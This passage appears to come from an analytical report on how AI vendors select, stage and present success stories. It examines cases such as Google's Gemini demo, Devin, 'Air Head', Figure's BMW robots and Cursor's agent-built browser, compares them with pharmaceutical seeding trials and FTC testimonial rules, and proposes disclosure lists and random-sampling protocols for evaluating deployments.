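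Challapally and colleagues interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. None of these was a random sample of companies or pilots. The researchers caution that their figures are only "directionally accurate", because the figures come from interviews rather than company accounts, and that organisations may have defined success differently.

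The 5% success figure applies to AI tools that companies build or buy for a specific task. The report gives the share of organisations that reached each stage, and the same shares for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT:

| Stage | Task-specific tools | General-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 60% | 80% |
| Ran a pilot | 20% | 50% |
| Implemented successfully | 5% | 40% |

Out of 100 organisations, 20 ran a pilot of a task-specific tool, and five of those 20 succeeded, a rate of 25%. The failure rate was therefore 75%, and the 95% figure is higher because it also counts the 80 organisations that never ran a pilot as failures. For general-purpose chatbots, 50 organisations ran a pilot and 40 of them, or 80%, went on to implement the chatbots successfully. The report added to the confusion by describing the 5% of organisations that succeeded with task-specific tools as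 a share of pilots in another passage.

A failure rate of 75% would still be bad news for vendors. But if the 5% comes from the 52 organisations in the interviews, it represents two or three of them. Even if those 52 had been a random sample, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 16%.

The standard for success was also demanding. The report counted a task-specific tool as successful only if users or executives judged that it had a marked or lasting effect on productivity or profit. Its methods section mentions measuring the return six months after the pilot. Many companies don't measure such effects, and a company with no measured return may still have had one. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute, which teaches marketers about AI, objected that a narrow focus on profit misses other benefits, such as greater efficiency. Kevin Werbach, a professor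 at the Wharton business school, complained that the report doesn't show how it arrived at 95%.

Some of the report's other findings fit poorly with its headline. It found that workers at over 90% of the companies surveyed used personal AI tools at work, although only 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription. The results of a company pilot would not include any time those workers saved. The report also estimated that about two-thirds of projects with outside partners reached deployment, compared with one-third of those that companies built themselves. Deployment is an easier standard to meet than a lasting effect on profit, but any average of those two rates is far above 5%.

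NANDA had an interest in the result too. The report attributes failures largely to tools that don't remember or learn from their users, and recommends agents that do, which is the kind of technology NANDA works on. The diagnosis may still be right, and plenty of pilots surely did fail. But readers who distrust a vendor's success stories because of how the vendor chose and counted them have the same reasons to distrust the 95% figure.

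## Staged demonstrations and studies run for marketing

Even a reader who knows how many attempts a vendor made can be wrong about what happened in the one it published. The vendor controls the demonstration's filming, editing and description, and any of these can give viewers a false idea of how the system got its result.

Staging means arranging or editing a demonstration so that viewers misjudge the conditions under which the vendor obtained the result. Those conditions include what the system received as input, how long it took, and how much people helped. A misleading description of what viewers are watching counts too. Staging is easy to confuse with some other practices:

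| Practice | What the vendor does | What viewers may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Picking a good case | Shows a real run that went well | How often the system does this well |
| Rehearsal | Practises on a task that it knows will work | How the system copes with unfamiliar tasks |
| Staging | Makes the conditions of a run look different from what they were | How the system got the result |
| Fraud | Knowingly claims a result that never happened | Whether the system got the result at all |

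A demonstration usually counts as staged if an ordinary viewer would believe something false about how the system got its result, and the truth would change their view of what the system can do. A television cook who takes a finished cake out of a second oven isn't staging anything in this sense, because viewers know how cookery programmes work. An AI vendor that cuts ten minutes of waiting without saying so may well be, because many viewers are trying to judge the speed. This test doesn't depend on the vendor's motives, which outsiders can seldom establish.

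### Gemini, Devin and "Air Head"

Google launched its Gemini models in December 2023 with a video in which Gemini seemed to chat aloud with someone about a drawing as they added each line, and to explain a trick that made a coin vanish. Google had actually given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts, and the model had replied in text. *Google's Multimodal Challenger* adds that Google left some of the prompts out of the video.

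Google had described how it made the Gemini demo video in a blog post for developers, but the controversy began when it confirmed the details to Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson. Deseret News (2023) summarised her findings. A note with the video said only that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the outputs. Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* called that an understatement, since no live conversation had taken place. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice-president, maintained that the video was "completely real" (Robison, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, 2023).

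The Decoder's *Google took a fake-it-till-you-make-it approach* (2023) acknowledges that Gemini could interpret the images. But Google's staff picked the frames, so the model did not have to notice which moments of the coin trick mattered, as anyone following it live would.

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, a coding agent. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Cognition said that the company had tried Devin on real jobs from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, and that "it could do those too". An accompanying video showed Devin working on one of these jobs. The next month Carl Brown, a software engineer with a YouTube channel, compared the video with the job advertisement. The customer had asked for instructions for setting up existing software, but Devin had written code instead. Some of the errors Devin fixed in the video were its own. "All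 of this stuff makes it look like Devin did a bunch of work," Brown said, as quoted in Futurism's *Blame Devin*.

Devin did write and debug code in the video, but that didn't show how reliably it could handle other tasks. It later failed 85% of the tasks that outsiders chose for it, according to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*.

The short film "Air Head", about a man with a yellow balloon for a head, is harder to classify. Shy Kids, a Toronto production company, made it in 2024 with early access to OpenAI's video generator Sora. Futurism reports that OpenAI presented the film without mentioning any extra editing. Patrick Cederberg of Shy Kids then described the editing openly in fxguide's interview *Actually using SORA* (2024).

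All the footage came from Sora, but the team corrected it by hand where the balloon was the wrong colour or had a face on it. They also sped up clips that had come out in slow motion, created a camera movement by cropping, sharpened the picture with other software, and added their own music and voice. Three people worked on it for about one and a half to two weeks.

Cederberg, who warned that his maths was bad, guessed that the team had generated 300 times as much footage as it used. For a minute and a half of film, that would be seven and a half hours, or at least 1,350 clips of up to 20 seconds each. He also spoke of "hundreds" of clips lasting 10 to 20 seconds, which would make the ratio lower but still mean that the team discarded nearly everything Sora produced.

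Editing like this would be acceptable in an ordinary film, where viewers expect it. "Air Head" is also good evidence of what skilled filmmakers could do with Sora. But it misled people who thought it showed what Sora produced from a prompt, and OpenAI, which was using the film to promote Sora, could have prevented that by adding a sentence disclosing the editing.

### Figure's robots at BMW

Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, signed an agreement with BMW, its best-known customer, in January 2024. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote on LinkedIn that Figure had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW.

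A BMW spokesman described a much smaller deployment in *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI* (Del Rey, 2025). At the time of Adcock's post, one robot at a time was practising in BMW's South Carolina factory outside production hours, picking up metal parts and placing them on a fixture for other machines to weld. In March it began doing this one task during live production. The spokesman would not say whether BMW had a single Figure robot or several taking turns, so "fleet" might be defensible, though "end-to-end operations" is much harder to defend.

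Around the end of March, Adcock posted a video with the words "This isn't a test". It showed one robot loading parts, much as BMW had described, while a second stood idle beside it. Figure did not answer Del Rey's questions, and BMW declined to comment on the discrepancies. Adcock publicly threatened to sue a publication over its coverage of the partnership. When asked at a conference in June whether the BMW work was a pilot or had commercial value, he talked about the technical benefits of having robots in a factory but gave no specifics, according to Temkin (2025), in *Figure AI CEO skips live demo, sidesteps BMW deal questions onstage*.

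The robots did go on to do sustained work. In the 2026 press release *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka says that the Figure 02 model supported production of more than 30,000 cars over ten months, and that BMW will try the model's successor on sorting parts. BMW calls the first deployment a successful pilot.

Robotics Press' *Figure AI* reports that more than 90,000 parts were handled in 1,250 hours over about 11 months, with over 99% placed accurately. That is about 26 hours a week, which a single robot could manage, and one part every 50 seconds, or roughly three parts per car. The claim "supported the production of 30,000 cars" is therefore true, but it would badly mislead a reader who took it to mean that robots built the cars.

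These totals are good evidence that a humanoid robot can do a repetitive job in a working factory for months, which many people doubted in early 2025. The February post was still inaccurate, because the robot was only practising at that point. The totals also don't show whether the robot was worth its cost, or how it compares with a conventional industrial arm doing the same job.

### Cursor's web browser

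Cursor makes software for writing code with AI. In January 2026, Lin's post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* described an experiment in which hundreds of AI agents spent nearly a week building a web browser "from scratch" and wrote over a million lines of code. The post included a video and a link to the code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that the browser "kind of works" and that the agents had run for a week without human intervention. His post had more than 6 million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

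Because the code was public, outsiders could test it. Two days after Lin's post, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) that the code would not compile, meaning that a computer could not turn it into a working program. The attempt produced 34 errors, and none of the last 100 commits (saved sets of changes) compiled cleanly either. Cursor had given no build instructions and had not marked any version as working.

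Within days, Cursor added instructions. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) reports following them on January 19 and getting a working browser. Google's home page was legible, though its buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign appeared near one of them. His own site looked mostly correct. He was impressed, and took the obvious glitches as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine.

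These results are compatible. Lin explained in an interview for Willison's *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026) that he let the agents leave small errors in the code because making every commit perfect slowed the whole system down, and other agents soon fixed the mistakes. Lin's later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, puts the peak rate at about 1,000 commits an hour. At that rate, 100 commits take six minutes, so failing to find a clean one among them is weaker evidence against the project than it sounds. Cursor could have avoided the argument by publishing one version that compiled.

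The phrase "from scratch" was more misleading. The agents had used Taffy, an existing page-layout library, and, as a stopgap, an existing JavaScript engine. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, was off when Lin demonstrated the browser in the interview because one of the agents had disabled it. Critics also accused Cursor of relying on Servo, an open-source browser engine. Red Hot Cyber reports that Lin rejected this and said the agents were developing the main components within the project. He later called the use of outside libraries an oversight in his instructions, and a later run banned specific ones.

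The claim about human intervention is true of the week itself, since Lin could not steer the agents once they had started. But he guided the project between runs, at intervals of days, by rewriting the instructions when he saw what had gone wrong. Early instructions, for example, had sent agents deep into features that few websites use.

In *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, The Register quotes Oliver Medhurst, a software engineer who used to work at Mozilla. He was impressed that the browser worked at all but said it was "definitely not a good browser engine", and pointed out that two existing engines do much more with less code. The company's staff did not really dispute this. One Cursor engineer told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

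The experiment shows that a large group of agents could work on one program for a week and produce something that displayed real web pages, but not that the task needed a large group. Later that month, Willison (2026) described how one engineer with a single agent had built a basic browser in three days, with 20,000 lines of code. The two browsers may differ a lot in what they can do, but the comparison makes the experiment's million lines look more like a drawback than an achievement.

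### Seeding trials

In all these cases, outsiders had to guess what the vendor intended. In a few cases from medicine, lawsuits revealed the intent by forcing drug companies to hand over their internal documents.

*The ADVANTAGE seeding trial* (Hill, Ross and colleagues, 2008) defines a seeding trial as a clinical study that is designed to look as if it answers a scientific question but is mainly marketing. According to *Seeding Trials* (Sox and Rennie, 2008), the company recruits hundreds of doctors, calls them investigators, and pays each of them to enrol a few patients. A few large medical centres could do the same science more efficiently, but the company wants the doctors to get used to prescribing its drug and to recommend it to colleagues.

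Merck began the ADVANTAGE trial in 1999, the year it launched the painkiller Vioxx. About 5,500 people with osteoarthritis took either Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen, at 600 sites. Over three months, 5.9% of the Vioxx group and 8.1% of the naproxen group stopped taking their drug.

Hill and colleagues were paid consultants to people suing Merck over heart problems linked to Vioxx. They searched about a million company documents and found roughly 100 that bore on the purpose of the Vioxx trial. According to one, a form nominating marketing staff for their work on the trial, one aim was to "accelerate uptake of Vioxx". In another, an employee conceded that the trial might be a seeding study but added, "let's not call it that in our internal documents". According to a memo quoted in The Hindu's *Vioxx* (2008), Merck recruited primary care doctors because they wrote about 60% of prescriptions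 in that market. Merck then tracked how often the participating doctors prescribed Vioxx and a competing drug, NEJM Clinician reports. According to Hill and colleagues, Merck hid the marketing purpose from the patients, the doctors and the ethics boards that approved the trial.

Merck denied that ADVANTAGE was a seeding trial. *Bad seed* (2008) sets out the company's argument that earlier trials had not settled whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach, and that doctors needed a comparison in ordinary practices. Jonathan Edelman of Merck said that its medical department had designed the trial, that the nomination form merely praised staff for using the research, and that the employee who wrote of a seeding study had misunderstood the term. He also said that the doctors had enrolled a fairly typical number of patients, closer to ten each than the planned six, a figure consistent with the overall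 totals.

Some of this is reasonable. Hill himself considered the science sound, and testing a drug in ordinary practices is often a good idea. But Merck was already running VIGOR, which addressed a closely related question and which Hill considered better designed. Merck also could not learn how the drug affected patients' stomachs from the doctors' later prescriptions.

The second well-documented case is STEPS, a 1990s trial of the epilepsy drug Neurontin (gabapentin) whose stated aim was to assess the drug's safety and effectiveness. Samuel Krumholz and two colleagues, who were also consultants in litigation, reviewed documents from two lawsuits and concluded in 2011 that the drug's maker had used the trial to get participating doctors to prescribe more of it. MDedge's *Details of 'Unethical' Gabapentin Trial Revealed* describes those doctors as duped.

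Without internal documents, people have to judge a study's purpose from its design. Sox and Rennie suggest looking for features such as a missing control group, far more patients than the question seems to warrant, or a short study of a chronic disease. *Clinical drug trials in general practice* applies this approach to a Norwegian trial of a heartburn drug, in which around 400 family doctors each enrolled only a handful of patients. Such features can justify suspicion but can't prove a motive, and a study run for marketing may not have all of them (ADVANTAGE had a control group).

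### Early access to AI systems

AI vendors also give selected users early access to new products. OpenAI gave Sora to selected production teams, and Cognition at first offered Devin only to a small group. Like Merck's investigators, these users get attention and status from taking part, and their peers may listen to them. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* cites evidence that doctors who take part in a drug trial prescribe differently afterwards, because they know the drug better and feel invested in its success. People who spend weeks with an unreleased AI model probably react similarly, and their praise can be sincere but biased.

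The comparison fails on deception, which Sox and Rennie consider essential to a seeding trial. Patients in ADVANTAGE took a drug with real risks because they thought they were contributing to research, whereas Shy Kids would have known that "Air Head" was not a controlled experiment. Early access can also improve the product. Cederberg recalls that OpenAI's researchers had barely thought about how filmmakers describe camera movements until his team asked.

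The seeding trial is better evidence than AI customer stories in two respects. Merck randomly assigned patients to the drugs and reported how many stopped taking each one, whereas AI customer stories rarely have a control group. Merck also wanted ordinary family doctors, because they wrote most of the prescriptions, so the trial's sites were probably more typical than those of its earlier trials, which had relied mainly on specialists. AI vendors usually showcase customers with more expertise than the typical user.

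A closer parallel would be a vendor that presented a customer pilot as research into whether its product worked, while its sales team picked the customers and judged the pilot by how many signed contracts. Readers could seldom prove this, but they could follow Sox and Rennie's advice to doctors, which is to pay less attention to why the company is running the study and more to whether the study addresses a question that earlier studies haven't answered.

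### What a viewer needs to know

Disclosing six facts would have prevented most of the confusion over these demonstrations. Many of those facts are now public for "Air Head" and Cursor's browser because the people who did the work later answered questions.

| | "Air Head" | Cursor's browser |
|---|---|---|
| Live or edited? | Edited film | Video and screenshots, with public code |
| Who chose the task? | The filmmakers | Cursor's engineer |
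| How many takes? | Hundreds of clips, perhaps over 1,000 | Several runs |
| What did people do? | Script, voice, music, editing and corrections | Wrote the instructions and revised them between runs |
| How long did it take? | One and a half to two weeks | About a week for the longest run, within a three-week research project |
| What did it cost? | Three people's time, plus computing | Trillions of tokens |

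Vendors can answer some of these questions truthfully and still mislead. The claim of "no human intervention" and the elapsed time should both cover the whole project, including any earlier runs that taught someone how to write the instructions. Lin had been working on the browser as a side project since November, so a team starting from nothing should not expect to finish in a week.

The cost of a demonstration should be given in money, because few viewers know what a trillion tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) would cost. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, a trillion would cost $1 million. R&D World describes Lin as having "an essentially unlimited token budget", which very few of Cursor's customers could give their own engineers.

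## How readers generalise from endorsements, and what disclosure can repair

Disclosing how a vendor obtained a result helps only if readers would otherwise draw the wrong conclusion and the disclosure changes their minds. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly on subjects other than AI. People tend to treat a selected case as typical. A general warning does little to stop them, but telling them what result is typical works much better.

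### Generalising from a selected case

In a 1980 experiment, the psychologists Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett gave people a vivid story about someone who abused the welfare system. According to Macmillan's textbook summary, *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, the story made people's attitudes to welfare less favourable whether the researchers had called the person typical or atypical of welfare recipients.

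However, a reader could accept that the case was rare and still come away angrier about welfare, so a change in attitude doesn't necessarily show a change in belief about how common such cases are. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, measured beliefs directly and paid people for getting them right. Each of their 186 students had a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls, of which 10%, 40% or 60% were red, all equally likely. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls and showed the student every red one but only a tenth of the blue ones. The student then guessed the share of red balls in the urn.

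This is roughly how a vendor publishes customer stories, with red balls as successes. Even in an urn with 10% red balls, about 53% of the balls on show would be red. The students differed only in what they knew about the selection:

| What students knew | How often they guessed 60% red |
|---|---|
| The exact rule for showing balls | 31.3% |
| That some balls were hidden, but not which | 53.1% |
| Nothing about hidden balls | 56.6% |

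The right answer was 60% about a third of the time, so students who knew the rule were close to unbiased. Knowing only that some balls were hidden barely helped. Students who didn't know the rule were just as confident as those who did, and having studied statistics did not protect them.

A story can sway people even when better evidence is available. *When and why do people act on flawed science?* describes an experiment in which recommendations from a handful of students influenced undergraduates' course choices more than the average ratings of hundreds did. *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* reports a similar effect in medicine. But *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* notes that while some reviews found stories more persuasive than statistics, a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found the opposite.

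### What people infer about AI

People who see an AI succeed have to guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of such guesses across 79 tasks. The guesses followed patterns consistent enough to predict with software, but the models' actual strengths did not follow the same patterns. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

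A stronger model can perform worse than a weaker one when mistakes have serious consequences, plausibly because people use a model only where they feel confident in it. They rarely use a weak model, but after seeing a strong one do well on some questions, they trust it on others where it fails. A showcase of a very hard task could have the same effect, since the tasks that are hard for AI systems are not the same as those that are hard for people. GPT-4 is now very old, and newer models may fit people's expectations better or worse.

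*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people assumed an AI would make the choices they would make themselves, about as much as they assumed this of other people. Their predictions were substantially less accurate for the AI. The experiment concerned choices rather than success at tasks, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

### Testing "results not typical"

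The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against deceptive advertising. From 1980, its guidelines gave advertisers two options when a testimonial was true but unusual. They could state the result customers generally got, or say that the testimonial had limited applicability. Many chose the second and added a line such as "results not typical", often in small print.

The marketing researchers Manoj Hastak and Michael Mazis tested such disclaimers for the FTC. For *The Effect of Consumer Testimonials and Disclosures on Ad Communication* (2003), they recruited 200 users of dietary supplements in seven shopping malls, all with breathing problems, low energy or chronic pain. One group read only a letter praising a supplement. The other five also read a booklet of 18 testimonials, and for four of these groups each page carried a boxed disclaimer in large type. The table gives the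 share of each group who thought the supplement would help at least half of the people who tried it, for the control groups and the two strongest disclaimers:

| What people read | Breathing | Energy | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 11.8% | 29.4% | 11.8% |
| Testimonials, no disclaimer | 70.6% | 70.6% | 79.4% |
| Testimonials, "You are not likely to have similar results" | 74.3% | 85.7% | 71.4% |
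| Testimonials that "do not prove our product works" | 70.6% | 73.5% | 67.6% |

None of the four disclaimers significantly reduced these figures. When asked what the booklet had communicated, only one of the 132 people who had seen a disclaimer mentioned it. With about 34 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a reduction of 20 percentage points, but in most comparisons the group with the disclaimer was, if anything, more convinced.

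A second study, which the FTC described in *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2008), used testimonials with specific numbers. In one advertisement, customers said they had lost between 48 and 72 pounds. Without a disclosure, 32.7% of people took this to mean that at least half of new users would lose at least 48 pounds. A disclaimer saying that readers were unlikely to get similar results lowered this to 19.5%. Stating that the average user lost 10 pounds lowered it to 0.1%. (All three figures leave out the 3.1% who gave the same answer about an advertisement with no numbers.)

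A strong disclaimer can help somewhat, but stating the typical result removed almost all of the misunderstanding. The gap between 10 pounds and 48 was unusually large, and the FTC noted that stating the typical result worked best in such cases.

The FTC's final rule, *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2009), ended the automatic protection for disclaimers. Advertising groups had objected that the FTC was relying on two studies of print advertisements. A law firm also submitted a telephone survey in which most people said they would expect different results from those in a testimonial. The FTC replied that respondents had not seen an actual advertisement, and that 31% of those asked about weight-loss programmes still expected to do at least as well as the person in the testimonial.

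### What the rule requires

The current version is section 255.2 of the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023). It assumes that a customer's experience of a key feature will usually imply that other customers can expect much the same. The advertiser needs evidence for that implication. An advertiser without such evidence should clearly state the generally expected result and have evidence for that result.

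In one of the FTC's examples, three homeowners say that a heat pump cut their monthly bills by $100, $125 and $150, but fewer than 20% of buyers save even $100. The FTC considers "results not typical" inadequate here and suggests wording such as "the average homeowner saves $35 per month".

Two of the FTC's weight-loss examples would apply equally well to AI pilots. In the first, a company truthfully reports that people who stay on its programme for six months typically lose 35 pounds, but only a fifth of those who start stay that long. The FTC says the company has to tell people what to expect if they *start*. An AI vendor that averages results only over customers who are still using its product makes the same mistake. In the second, the mean weight loss is 15 pounds but the median is eight, because a few people lose a great deal, so the company should use the median.

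The rule allows testimonials that nobody would take as typical. Three people praising a film are only giving their opinions, and the FTC has said that a casino can advertise a $100,000 jackpot without implying that most gamblers win one. An advertiser can also describe exceptional circumstances in full, such as a diet of shakes and raw vegetables with six hours of exercise a day. An AI vendor could similarly explain that its own engineers spent three months at the customer's office.

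Taha and Petrocelli's *Advertising Opinions* cites "substantial evidence" that consumers often mistake unusual advertised results for typical ones. The distinction between opinions and results matters for AI because the same story often includes both, such as "our engineers love it" and "it halved our costs".

### How far the rule reaches AI showcases

The Guides are the FTC's interpretation of the law, so in court the FTC would still have to prove that an advertisement was deceptive. But the Guides' wording easily covers a customer story. An endorser can be an institution, and an organisation's name can count as an endorsement, so even a page of client logos might qualify.

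Scientists' accounts can also count as endorsements. A film review becomes an endorsement when the studio quotes it in an advertisement, and the same reasoning should apply to a scientific paper that a vendor quotes on a product page. The FTC's *Disclosure of material connections* (2025) also requires the advertisement to disclose any connection, such as a payment, that readers would not expect and that might affect the endorser's credibility.

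It is less clear whether readers would take such accounts as typical. They probably see an announcement that a model has proved a famous theorem much as they see the casino's jackpot, since few expect to prove one themselves. A story about a firm that halved its support costs is much closer to the heat pump. Professional buyers may be more sceptical than the mostly elderly shoppers in the first disclaimer study, but that study included nobody buying software for a company. Statements to investors fall mainly under securities law, which a different agency enforces.

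The research suggests that the caveats AI vendors already use probably don't do enough to correct readers' impressions. OpenAI's warning about how it selected its GPT-5 science cases is more candid than most, but it doesn't tell readers what a typical result looks like.

#### Enforcement over AI claims

The FTC acts on claims made to businesses. In *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper counted 13 cases since 2024 over exaggerated or false AI claims. Seven of the latest eight involved marketing to businesses.

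One of the clearest cases about performance concerned Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as more than 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing, whereas customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy. On non-academic AI-generated text, it was right about 53% of the time. The central issue was Workado's lack of evidence for the kinds of text its customers cared about. Workado settled, and the order requires it to have reliable evidence for future claims and to describe that evidence on its website within a day of making them.

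In May 2026 the FTC announced a case against CMG, a media company, and two smaller marketing firms. According to DLA Piper, the companies had told small businesses that an AI tool called "Active Listening" would pick up relevant conversations from smart devices and use them to target ads. The FTC alleged that the companies used no such tool and were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The three companies agreed to pay $930,000. Selling a product that allegedly did not exist is very different from telling a true story about an unusually successful customer.

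Penalties can also be small in practice. A settlement with the start-up Air AI over its claims to entrepreneurs and small businesses included an $18 million judgment, but CFO Dive reports that the operators will pay only $50,000 because they cannot afford the rest.

According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC now brings fewer cases about what AI products can do, but still pursues companies that deceive customers about those capabilities. The National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's self-regulator, addresses some subtler problems, though its decisions do not have the force of law. Another Holland & Knight article (2026) lists the division's concerns, including marketing features before they are available, demonstrations that imply performance the AI can't consistently deliver, and productivity claims that rest on users' impressions.

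### A disclosure list for AI case studies

A vendor could fit most of what a reader needs on one page. The table below overlaps with the shortcomings Terence Tao identified in claims about AI mathematics, and adds questions that matter more to a buyer. The last column applies the list to Anthropic's story about Advantage Solutions, whose headline saving of 70,000 hours depends on a tool the company has not finished.

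| Item | What the vendor should state | For Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Who chose the case, and whether they had seen the results | Whether Anthropic chose Advantage before or after its pilot |
| Eligible cases | How many customers started something similar, and their median result | Results at all companies that ran comparable pilots |
| Attempts | How many projects or runs the customer tried | How many of the 100-plus ideas from staff it tried |
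| Failures | What the customer abandoned, and how often the system makes mistakes | Which ideas failed, and how often the photo tool misses a problem |
| Model version | The model, its date and any special settings | The model that reads the photographs |
| Labour | Hours worked by the customer, the vendor and consultants | Hours from Advantage, Anthropic and the consultancy Tenex |
| Cost | The full cost, including set-up, training and checking | Spending on the tool, set against the hours it saves |
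| Baseline | How long the work took before, and how anyone measured it | Timings from a sample of paper checks |
| Payments | Fees, discounts, credits or early access | Anything of value Advantage received for taking part |
| Checking | Who verified the result, and what they could see | An outsider's measurement once the tool is in use |

The published story includes partial answers to a few of these questions, such as how long a paper check takes (20 to 30 minutes). At that rate, saving 70,000 hours means eliminating 140,000 to 210,000 checks a year, or more if taking and reviewing a photograph also takes time. A reader can't judge the projection without knowing how many checks Advantage does.

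A long list of disclosures at the bottom of the page would probably work no better than a boxed disclaimer, so the most important facts should go next to the claim. Anthropic could have written that Advantage *expects* to save 70,000 hours a year, about 0.1% of the labour hours it manages, and then given the median saving at comparable customers, if Anthropic knew it.

### Confidentiality and cost

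Customers may not want competitors to know what they spend, or that a project failed. This is a good reason not to name them, but a vendor can report that 60 customers started a pilot and 25 were still using the product after six months without identifying anyone. This is harder in a small market. If only three banks have tried a product and the vendor reports one failure, people in the industry may guess which bank it was. The vendor could instead group banks with other financial firms, though the figure would be less informative.

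Cost was one of the main objections to the FTC's rule. Weight-loss companies argued that customers varied too much for a typical result to mean anything, and that tracking them all would be expensive. The FTC accepted that costs would rise for companies that had not tracked results, but thought most sellers of proven products already had suitable data. It suggested that companies could limit testimonials to a group whose typical result they knew. The FTC did not consider it unfair that new companies might have to advertise something else until they had enough data.

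Much of this applies to AI. A vendor can easily record the model version, the payments and its own staff's hours during the project. Measuring savings across all customers is harder, because the customers hold the data and many never recorded how long the work took before. But a vendor that doesn't know its typical result can say so, which would help a buyer judge the evidence behind the story.

### What disclosure cannot repair

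Readers may not be able to work out the average result even if a vendor discloses exactly how it chose its case. The students with the urns could correct for selection because they knew how the computer hid balls and had only three possible answers. Suppose a vendor discloses that a customer who saved 40% of its time had the best result out of 100. If savings follow a bell curve, the best of 100 will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The average saving would then be about 27.5% if the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, but only about 2.5% if it is 15. To know which average is right, the reader needs results from the other customers.

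Journalists and colleagues may also repeat the headline claim without the disclosure, and the FTC's advertising rule does not require them to include the typical result.

Disclosure also depends on the vendor's honesty and record-keeping. If a vendor says that 25 of 60 pilots succeeded, a reader can't tell whether it left out another 40 it had reclassified as "trials", or counted a pilot as successful because the customer renewed its contract. An outsider would need access to the full customer list to find out.

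## How a third party could sample deployments and tasks

An outsider with access to a vendor's full customer list could choose customers at random and find out how each one's deployment went, rather than only look for failures the vendor left out. The protocol below is a proposal based on methods that survey researchers and programme evaluators already use. About a hundred deployments are enough for a rough answer.

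### A proposed protocol

Suppose a vendor has published 12 stories about companies whose support teams became much faster with its AI assistant. A researcher who wants to know how companies usually get on with it could take these steps:

1. Write down the claim and the target population. "The assistant makes support teams faster" is too vague to test. A better version is that most companies that began paying for it in the first half of 2026 were handling at least 20% more queries per staff hour six months later.
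2. Obtain a sampling frame that covers this population.
3. Divide the frame into strata, or groups of similar customers, by size, sector and how skilled the users are.
4. Draw customers at random from each stratum.
5. Publish the outcome measure before contacting anyone, along with a rule for customers that stop using the product.
6. Replace each customer that refuses with another random one from the same stratum, and record the refusal.
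7. Publish the result for every customer drawn, without names if necessary.

The population in this example includes companies that gave up on the assistant.

A before-and-after comparison shows how customers' results changed, but not whether the assistant caused the change. If a customer agrees, the researcher can also randomly choose which of its staff get the assistant first and compare them with the rest.

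The choice of frame decides much of what the study can show:

| Frame | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's customer list | Everyone who has paid for the system | The vendor controls it |
| Procurement records | Public bodies that bought the system | They leave out private companies |
| Business register | Every registered company | Most companies on it may not use the system |
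| Fixed task list | Tasks rather than customers | It doesn't show how much users gain |

A business register has the great advantage that the vendor can't edit it, but it can be expensive to use. If 2% of companies use the assistant, the researcher has to contact about 4,800 of them to find 96 users.

#### Strata and caps

Suppose the vendor has 2,000 customers, of which 1,400 are small, 500 medium and 100 large. A sample of 96 in the same proportions has 67 small companies, 24 medium ones and only five large ones, which is too few to estimate the success rate at large companies reliably. The researcher could instead draw 32 of each, but would have to weight the results by each group's share of customers. If the assistant succeeds at 30% of small companies, 50% of medium ones and 80% of large ones, the plain average of the three groups is 53%, while the true rate across all customers is 37.5%.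 Equal groups also make the overall estimate less precise, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points rather than nine.

A customer's size and sector are easy to look up, but no customer list records how skilled the users are. Education researchers have a similar problem, because national school databases omit many factors that affect whether a teaching programme works. Olsen (2022), in *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies*, suggests taking the missing information from a survey of a representative sample of schools and using it to cap the number of each type in a trial. In one example, a trial of a maths programme needs 40 schools, and a survey shows that 16% of schools keep children with the same teacher for several years, so the trial should include six or seven such schools. Recruiters ask each interested school whether it does this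 and turn away any that would take the trial over its limit, which can be slightly above the target.

The same method would work for AI. If a survey showed that 20% of customers had staff working full-time on AI, a study of 96 customers would need about 19 such customers. With a tolerance of five percentage points, it could include no more than 24.

Caps are useful when random sampling isn't possible, because a researcher can apply them to any method of recruitment. But they balance only the characteristics the researcher asks about. In the trials of Opower's energy letters, known differences between sites explained less than a third of the decline in savings.

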